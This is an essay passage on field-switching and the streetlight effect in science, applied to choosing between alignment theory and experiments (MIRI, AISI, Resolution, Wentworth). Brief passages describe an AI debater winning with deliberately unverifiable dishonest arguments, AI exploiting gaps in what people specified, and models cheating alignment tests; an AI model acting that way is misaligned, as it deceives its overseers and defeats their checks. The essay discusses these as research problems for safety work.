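*The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest study of changing fields, covering more than 25 million papers and more than 1.7 million US patents. The study scores each paper from 0 to 1 by comparing the journals it cites with those its authors had cited in recent work. A score of 0 means the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 means no overlap. The papers closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4% chance of being among the 5% most cited in their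 field and year, compared with 2.2% for the papers furthest away.

Some people change fields because their work is going badly, and they might have done badly anywhere. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas. When other people's papers that researchers had relied on were retracted as unsound, those researchers moved further from their earlier work and their impact fell. COVID-19 drew in scientists from many fields. Papers on it attracted unusually many citations, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse than the others. So moving can carry a penalty even when there is a very good reason to move. An engineer who turned to the pandemic in 2020 may have done worse work on it than a virologist, and still have done more good than by staying in engineering.

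The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of working papers, had an earlier version reviewed in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The reviewer praises the data but thinks the study doesn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggests other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards. If credit for work in a new field takes longer to arrive, early citations will make a move look worse than it was.

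The penalty for changing fields seems small at the start of a career, at least in admissions to doctoral programmes. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) estimates that an average-sized change of field lowers an applicant's chance of a place by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, a relative fall of 5.3%. Applicants with a recommender in the new field seemed to lose less, although the main estimate of this difference was too uncertain to rely on. Nearly all the researchers at MIRI's 2013 workshops were under 30, so they may have been more like these applicants than like established professors. But admissions committees judge promise, so these estimates don't show how changing fields affects the research people go on to produce.

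### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most public medical research in the United States, let scientists propose almost anything but also set money aside for particular topics. Myers studied 453 of these targeted calls from 2006 to 2009. He used text-comparison software to score how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how that similarity and the amount of money available affected the decision to apply. More money attracts more competitors, which discourages applications, so he also estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect. Without that adjustment, money would have seemed to matter much less than it does.

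A topic's closeness to scientists' past work mattered far more to them than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. Myers found that scientists value a topic one standard deviation closer to their past work about as much as a fourfold increase in expected grant money. The abstract of a 2018 draft, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year.

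A standard deviation is also a small change of topic. Myers describes a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be a close next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in the same animals, would be about one standard deviation further away. If moving a virologist from one virus to another takes that much money, MIRI could hardly have expected a modest grant to turn a logician into a machine learning researcher.

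But Myers measured what scientists are willing to do, which depends on taste as well as skill. Someone who turns down four times the money to keep their subject may be much worse at the alternative, or may just love the subject. The first explanation would support MIRI's appeal to comparative advantage and the second would support its critics, but Myers's estimate can't distinguish between them. Part of the cost of switching is equipment, since a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. A mathematician who takes up machine learning has no such instruments to replace, although large experiments need a lot of computing power.

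The scientists who changed direction seem to have done well. Myers (2024) reports in his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, that the new directions lasted and that targeted grants led to at least as many papers as ordinary grants. He thinks more productive scientists may have applied for the targeted grants. If so, selection makes moving look better here than it would be for an average scientist, though it could easily have the opposite effect in the citation data. Neither result is much evidence about a mathematician whose employer persuades them to move into machine learning.

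Scientists' reluctance to change fields can also benefit others. In the same slides, Myers describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that sells now and one that may sell later. A scientist who improves the second technology early may earn nothing from it, because someone else may have surpassed the improvement by the time there is a market. Society still benefits, since the later work builds on the earlier. Scientists therefore spend too little time on the second technology, and those who are stuck in an unfashionable field partly make up for this. Myers remarks that getting stuck is great if the field turns out to be valuable. This is a respectable argument for having a few theorists who refuse to follow deep learning, even if they refuse purely out of taste. So far, though, AI has only moved further towards neural networks,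 so their refusal has not yet had this benefit.

### Crowding among mathematicians

The collapse of the Soviet Union let economists study what mathematicians do when their field becomes crowded. *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that nearly 10% of Soviet mathematicians left the country, many of them for the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed in relative isolation and was strong in particular fields, such as partial differential equations, so some American fields suddenly had many more people while others hardly changed.

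*Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received the most Soviet émigrés. Crowding in those fields outweighed the attraction of learning from the newcomers' ideas. A companion paper, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans whose research overlapped with the émigrés' became less productive. They were also more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper.

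This supports the argument from neglectedness, and gives some support to leaving machine learning safety to others once they had taken it up. But part of the Americans' loss may have come from competition for a fixed number of jobs and journal pages, which would hurt them even if mathematics as a whole gained. The people who changed fields also stayed within mathematics. A mathematician who leaves differential equations for a neighbouring subject gives up much less than one who starts training neural networks.

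### How a middling option can stop a search

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that the effect, which critics usually blame on laziness or narrow training, can also arise among perfectly rational people who have no special skills.

In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value in two periods. After the first period, everyone sees what the chosen projects are worth and chooses again. Any number of people can choose the same project, and each gets its full value. One example has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average. The expected payoffs are as follows.

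| Situation | First period | Second period | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, and each person tries a different project | 3.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Everyone knows of a project worth 6 and chooses it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| One person explores while the others choose the 6 (explorer's payoff) | 3.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Four people explore while one chooses the 6 (each explorer's payoff) | 3.6 | 11.3 | 14.9 |

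When people have no information, every project looks the same, so they lose nothing by exploring. They spread out, and there is a 67% chance that somebody finds a project worth 15. If they instead know of a project worth 6, a lone explorer gives up 2.4 in the first period for a 20% chance of gaining 9 in the second, an expected gain of only 1.8. So nobody explores or finds the project worth 15, and all five people are worse off than if they had known nothing.

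They would do better if four of them agreed to explore. But if one of the four went back to the known project while the other three explored, that person's expected payoff would rise from 14.9 to 16.4. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore blame free-riding, in which each person wants someone else to do the searching. Learning about a project does harm when the project is good enough to tempt each person but much worse than the best. Learning that a project is worthless does no such harm, because people avoid it and keep exploring.

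An online experiment with 180 participants tested this in December 2024. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems over two periods. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20% chance of hiding a ruby and a 20% chance of hiding a diamond, the most valuable. In some rounds the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem at the start. When they revealed a ruby, the share of the other mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points, and groups were 56 points less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Their earnings fell by only about 5%, because the ruby was itself fairly valuable. The fall in earnings greatly understates the harm to a group that badly needs the diamond.

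Competition weakened the effect. When only three people could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, and this estimate was only marginally significant. Revealing a ruby made no difference when only one person could profit from each mountain.

### Genes and mice

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Their example of a tempting lead comes from Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1 and concentrated on it, and they did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. The early leads for Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, were all weak, so researchers searched widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had received a similar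 number of publications.

Two diseases are too few to establish a pattern, so Hoelzemann and colleagues compared several thousand, using a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. They counted links in the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs and the next 30% as middling. Diseases whose best link by 2000 was middling were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak links, and the breakthrough came 1.7 years later on average. The paper's abstract gives 16 percentage points, but the main results support the smaller figure.

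A disease with a middling lead may have no better gene to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore looked at only the diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, and they still found a delay. They also used the fact that researchers tend to study genes shared with mice first because experiments on mice are cheap, which closely resembles searching under a streetlight. For some diseases, the shared genes happen to include many middling ones, so this convenience makes a middling early lead more likely. With this method, the estimated drop in breakthroughs rises to 60 points. That estimate is hard to compare with the 10.5 points found earlier, because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a breakthrough in 2000.

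The genetic data also don't show that competition among many researchers solves the problem. A middling lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 16 percentage points for diseases that few scientists studied, and had no significant effect for diseases that many studied. But the estimated delays were nearly the same, 2.5 years for the first group and 2.3 for the second, and the second estimate is very imprecise.

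### Applying the results to alignment

All these studies rely on a measure of success that the people involved more or less accept, such as citations, the price of a gem or the score of a gene. Alignment has no such measure. A much-cited paper may do nothing to make an AI safe, and a useful one may attract few citations because hardly anyone works on its subject. This weakens the comparison with the pivot penalty. It weakens the comparison with the model of the streetlight effect even more, because that model assumes everyone knows that the middling project is middling.

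It is unclear which research agenda the streetlight effect describes. A critic of MIRI would say that crisp mathematical problems are the tempting option. A defender could answer that experiments on existing AI systems fit the description better, since they give quick, public results that others can build on, and that agent foundations is one of the unexplored alternatives. The defender has the stronger case on free-riding, because MIRI could hardly leave the exploring to others in 2013, when very few others were working on the problem. Free-riding is a more plausible worry for a newcomer who joins an established line of research and hopes that somebody else will look for a better one.

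MIRI's history seems to fit the finding that a partial success can keep researchers in place longer than a failure. Its agent foundations team kept working for years after partial successes such as logical induction, whereas its leaders dropped the search for an alternative to gradient descent as their main work once it had plainly failed. Logical induction may be worth much more than a ruby, but nobody can measure its value.

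The pivot penalty is useful mainly as a rough exchange rate, like the one between the theorist and the engineer. Taken at face value, the penalty means that the largest kind of move cuts a researcher's chance of a top paper from 7.4% to 2.2%, so moving is worthwhile only if a success in the new field is worth more than about 3.4 times as much. Suppose a theorist thinks that a first-rate result in agent foundations has a 10% chance of mattering for safety, and that a first-rate experimental result has a 50% chance. The experimental result is then worth five times as much, and the theorist should move. If the theorist puts the chance for agent foundations at 20% instead, the experimental result is worth only two and a half times as much, and the theorist should stay. This calculation probably understates the case for moving, because it treats every later paper as if it were the first in the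 new field, when a researcher who spends a few years there builds up new skills.

MIRI's disappointing first year of machine learning research, in 2016, is consistent with the penalty for changing fields. But only three people switched, and most of the work on the new agenda ended before anyone could see whether they would catch up.

The penalty for changing fields also falls on individual researchers, whereas an institute can hire people from other fields. The penalty is a fair reason for MIRI's mathematicians to have stayed with mathematics, but it does little to justify the decision to hire mathematicians.

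## 2023 to 2026: who should do alignment theory now

MIRI's turn to policy left open whether anyone else should do alignment theory. Theorists and machine learning researchers kept arguing about it. They again appealed to both comparative advantage and the streetlight effect, sometimes to support the opposite side from before.

### Experiment or proof

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained that hardly anyone was tackling what he saw as the central difficulty, that people cannot supervise a system much better than they are at the work it does. He accepted an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and thought many of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to real models. He was very sceptical of MIRI's kind of work on decision theory. He also doubted Paul Christiano's newer research,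 which he described as an attempt to solve alignment "via galaxy-brained math proofs". Nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often using crude tricks and intuition, and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way.

Aschenbrenner was right about the history, but that history is about making systems more capable. A trick that makes a model more capable raises its test score, so researchers know at once to keep it. Alignment is different by his own account. He imagined a future model designing an even more advanced one, along with a safety method too complicated for anyone to check. If nobody can check it, trial and error loses the feedback that made it work so well in deep learning.

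Aschenbrenner partly allowed for this. His objection was to theory that is never tested on models. The research he most admired started by working out which methods might still work once human supervision failed, and then tried them on existing models. One example was a way to detect whether a model is being honest without relying on human labels.

David Manheim, who had helped sort the arguments for MIRI's agenda in 2022, defended mathematical research later in 2023, though not in response to Aschenbrenner specifically. He agreed that neglecting work that mattered for the coming decade would be foolish. But he thought existing methods might control AI about as capable as people for ten or twenty years and then fail on far more capable AI, so theorists might have time to produce something useful before then.

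Manheim also named two conditions under which people should put machine learning first. One was that safety research on language models was still badly short of money, in which case a donation would do more good there. The other was that everyone suited to mathematical safety research was just as well suited to machine learning, in which case they should perhaps do that instead. He thought neither condition held, but gave no figures for either. He used comparative advantage better than MIRI did in 2013 and 2018, because he compared mathematics with machine learning rather than with outreach and specified what would make his argument fail.

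### Staff and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, about twice as many as in 2022. A rough tally of its entries for individual organisations suggests that few of these people did theory.

| Kind of organisation | Full-time staff in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying the insides of trained networks) | 122 |
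| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| AI control (getting safe work from a model that may be hostile) | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Alignment Research Center, a theory group | 4 |

These figures are guesses based mostly on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Commenters thought the AI companies had more safety researchers than estimated. The table also leaves out independent researchers, such as the team that left MIRI in 2024, and counts some quite mathematical groups under interpretability. Even if the true number of theorists were three times the estimate, they would be a small part of the field.

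One more person would increase the number of people in the agent foundations groups by 12.5% and in the interpretability groups by about 0.8%. If neglectedness were all that mattered, a newcomer would do about fifteen times as much good in agent foundations as in interpretability. But a newcomer would add 9% to AI control, an experimental subject, so neglectedness gives little reason to prefer agent foundations to AI control.

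Funding has changed more than staffing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The 60 successful projects were in subjects such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. AISI planned to open another round in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

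In June 2026 researchers from AISI and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how networks learn, founded the nonprofit Resolution to combine theory with experiments. They wrote that no large alignment organisation focused on theory, and planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, then committed $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Coefficient Giving's chief executive called this its biggest technical AI safety grant yet (Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). It is 320 times what the same funder gave MIRI after the 2016 review.

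Manheim's point about money is therefore weaker than it was. Machine learning safety may not be short of money, but some kinds of theory are no longer short of it either. Resolution's founders say that one thing now limiting spending is a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new teams.

No one has yet directly tested his point about skills. The penalty scientists face for changing fields suggests that he was right on average, but mathematicians have options besides agent foundations and engineering. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to neural networks. A mathematician's training may well be a reason to do theory, but it doesn't determine which theory to work on.

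### How AISI chooses problems for mathematicians

In May 2025, UK AISI published a plan for recruiting theorists. Like MIRI's workshops, it offers outsiders precise problems in their own subjects, but AISI's researchers choose the problems differently. They start with a proposed way to train a safe AI, write out the argument that the result would be safe, and look for gaps. When they can turn a gap into a question in, say, complexity theory, they fund a complexity theorist to work on it.

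One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue about a question and training rewards the winner. Its proponents hope that honesty is the best way to win. But a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so complicated that an honest one would need an exponentially long time to find the flaw. Complexity theorists can look for debate rules that prevent this without an opinion about AI, just as MIRI's mathematicians could work on Löb's theorem without one.

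This method makes relevance easier to check, because researchers can see from the written argument what a theorem would contribute, and which problems to drop if they give up on debate. One reader of the plan didn't expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. AISI's team believed that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists. They also warned that researchers who can't tell which problems matter most tend to choose ones that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable", which extends the streetlight criticism to both theoretical and empirical work.

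### Wentworth's charge against the experimenters

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) made the charge of a streetlight effect mainly against mainstream alignment research, most of which is experimental. He believed that the large majority of researchers were working on problems because they were easy, not because solving them might be necessary for humanity to survive. He referred readers elsewhere for the arguments that this was true, and tried instead to explain how it had happened.

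His main explanation is selection. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field. Alice studies how to get an AI to report what it really knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and soon has some small results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is producing something, though it is very hard to measure whether his work helps.

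Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems produce enough results to stay, but only 20% of those on hard ones do. After two years, 32 people remain on the easy problems and 2 on the hard ones, whether or not the hard problems matter. So the small number of people in agent foundations is poor evidence that the field examined the subject and rejected it. As Wentworth says, the easy problems could also turn out to be the right ones.

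He thought AI companies choose among theories in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race and needs a safety strategy hears from two thinkers, and one says alignment is incompatible with racing. The company adopts the other's view, or a version even friendlier to racing.

Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. Carol, working on the same problem as Alice, notices that tampered sensors would also corrupt the feedback she needs for trial and error. She briefly wonders how to do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, for example that the easier problem is a step forward or that future AIs will solve the rest. Usually she doesn't think about it at all, because her friends treat her work as useful.

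To fix this, Wentworth wanted the field to stop recruiting mainly through effective altruist student clubs, which he thought attracted fairly typical science students. He wanted people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and thought they should form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He wrote that physicists who grasp the hard problems "tend to immediately see footholds".

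The selection model is convincing, but the account of flinching is much less so. Wentworth says someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation, so Carol has no way to show she had a good reason. MIRI faced the same difficulty when critics said it had invented its reasons. Seeing a foothold also doesn't distinguish the physicists from Bob, who feels he is making progress too. A separate community of people who find the same problems promising would be exposed to the selection Wentworth describes, with fewer outsiders to object.

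### The replies

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an exception. He believed that mathematical research on alignment was neglected and might be crucial, but he called blanket dismissals of other work silly. He saw value in interpretability, debate, and demonstrations of alarming behaviour that influence policy. He also worried that insulting experimenters would make it harder to win support for theory. He wrote that in many possible futures theory arrives too late or can't produce what is needed, and that where it succeeds, it will succeed by engaging with quite ordinary systems.

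He quoted Adam Shai, who studies how networks represent what they learn. Shai thought that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that theirs works better, preferably in a concrete experiment or model, because it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful ideas. This is good advice for a theory of trained networks, but it is harder to follow when the theory is about systems that nobody has built.

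Another person replying to Gietelink Oldenziel thought experimental work was valuable but far less neglected, so one more researcher would do more good working on theory. This is a better argument for theory than Wentworth's, because it still works if every experimenter has chosen sensibly. The disagreement is then about whether the theory is relevant enough.

Some of the replies were about this. One commenter compared studying a mind through its neurons to learning arithmetic by examining a calculator's transistors. Another was doubtful and asked whether we should explain why children look like their parents through noses and eyebrows, through genes, or through the connection between the two. Neither example shows at what level researchers should study an AI.

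In a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critic wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and thought most of the essay amounted to a complaint that the average researcher didn't share Wentworth's tastes. A more favourable reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

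In 2025 another writer on LessWrong defended searching under the streetlight by pointing to ChatGPT, which was adapted from GPT-3, a larger version of GPT-2, which came from a series of small changes to earlier networks. The writer argued that if the hard parts of alignment need ideas far beyond anything people have now, researchers have to start with what they can reach and keep checking whether they are any closer to the hard parts. Much of the work will lead nowhere, but nobody knows in advance which parts.

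Muehlhauser had used nearly the same argument in 2013 to defend MIRI's work on easy mathematical problems. The argument has the same gap when experimenters use it. Each step towards ChatGPT produced a measurably better model, so researchers knew which steps to build on. Alignment researchers can measure how well today's models behave, but not their progress towards aligning much more intelligent systems.

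### What would tell each side to move

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and another founder of Resolution, described two possible worlds in an October 2025 talk, written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", a capable AI finds and exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a safety method has to withstand the worst case. In "Basinland", training tends to pull a model towards good behaviour once the model is close enough to it, so several partial solutions can add up to a full one. Irving said that nobody knows which of the two worlds we live in.

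Good behaviour in ordinary tests would be strong evidence in Basinland and very weak evidence in Adversaria, so experimenters and theorists assign different values to p partly because they imagine different worlds. Evidence about which world we live in should influence both camps, and each camp can also say what it would count as a failed search.

AISI's plan includes a suitable test for experimenters. One team trains a model to have bad goals, using any data and methods within a limit on computing power. A second team then applies its alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. If a method keeps failing this test, or works on each generation of models and fails on the next, its supporters should look for a different approach. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a more capable model might find ways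 to cheat that current models can't.

Theorists could try to use their theory to predict something about a trained network that an engineer would not otherwise expect. Dewey looked for results of roughly this kind in 2017 and found none. Resolution's founders, theory's best-funded supporters, admit that no existing theory nonprofit has yet changed how people train the most advanced models. A theorist who still can't make such a prediction after several more years with far more money and AI assistance should lower p. Someone whose theory is about much more advanced AI can object that present networks are the wrong test, but then has to name another.

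Resolution's founders also say that finding obstacles would count as a result, and that they want to stay independent of the AI companies partly so that they can speak out about any they find. An organisation that expects credit for reporting a dead end has less reason to exaggerate its progress.

### When proof is cheap

In 2026 AI systems are proving major theorems. For example, they have disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a mathematician describes colleagues who fear for their jobs and others who are joining AI companies without having thought about the dangers for even five minutes.

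AI has changed how much a mathematician's training is worth to alignment. Suppose a mathematician needs 2 months to find and state a useful problem and 10 months to solve it, while a philosopher needs 1 month to find and state one and 35 months to solve it. The mathematician produces a result in one year and the philosopher in three. If AI cuts the time for the proof to 1 month for both, the mathematician needs 3 months in total and the philosopher needs 2. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how AI can remove an advantage in proving things. Wei Dai thought in 2011 that the main problems were philosophical, and that view matters more now than it did then.

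Mathematicians do more than prove things. Someone in the same discussion said that mathematicians invent languages for things people could not previously see. Resolution's founders think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They wrote in June that AI models did not yet have as much research taste as the best human researchers. They plan to have experienced people choose research directions while AI models do much of the mathematics and run experiments.

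In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians into the field on similar grounds. He divides building an AI system into defining what it should do, measuring that, training, testing and deployment, and thinks the first two steps need mathematicians as well as philosophers and economists. In one of his examples, an AI tool produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. A proof checker can't find this mistake because the proof itself is valid.

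An old result of MIRI's researchers and their collaborators shows how the work now divides. FairBot is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem gets them out of this:

1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
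2. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. The proof system can verify this, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves φ itself, and both programs cooperate.

The theorem that was an obstacle to trusting a successor makes cooperation possible here. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have now put arguments of this kind into the proof checker Lean, with software that automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Levine next asks how long the proofs have to be when the programs can search only up to a fixed length. An AI system might well answer that, but a proof can't settle whether real AI agents will ever deal with one another by reading code and searching for proofs.

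Stating problems is getting easier too. While Levine was writing the paper, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, which he has released for other mathematicians to work on. A long list of problems is useful only to someone who can tell which ones matter, and the discussion in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* was discouraging on this point. One participant thought that many agent foundations problems were either badly defined or too hard, and the mathematician who had started the discussion agreed. Someone who had worked on such problems until a couple of years earlier doubted that anyone could even point newcomers to the parts that matter.

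Better tools for proof should shorten a search under the streetlight. In the earlier example, the searcher should leave the light after two failures, but if AI raises q there from 50% to 95%, one failure is enough. This works only for people who count failures, though, and AI also makes it easier to produce a theorem and call it progress. Xiaoyu He, a mathematician who thinks many problems in AI safety really are mathematical, also says that mathematicians cope with heavy subjects by turning to "enticing little puzzles" (quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026)).

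AI also weakens the argument that mathematicians should stay with mathematics because they would be poor at experiments. Coding agents have improved so much since late 2025 that Resolution's founders think they can now automate experiments. A mathematician can use one to test an idea on a real network without first becoming an engineer, and an engineer can ask a model for a proof. The founders still see an advantage in theory, because a proof gives researchers another way to reject false progress. As these tools improve, the choice between theory and experiments should depend less on a person's training and more on which problems are worth solving.
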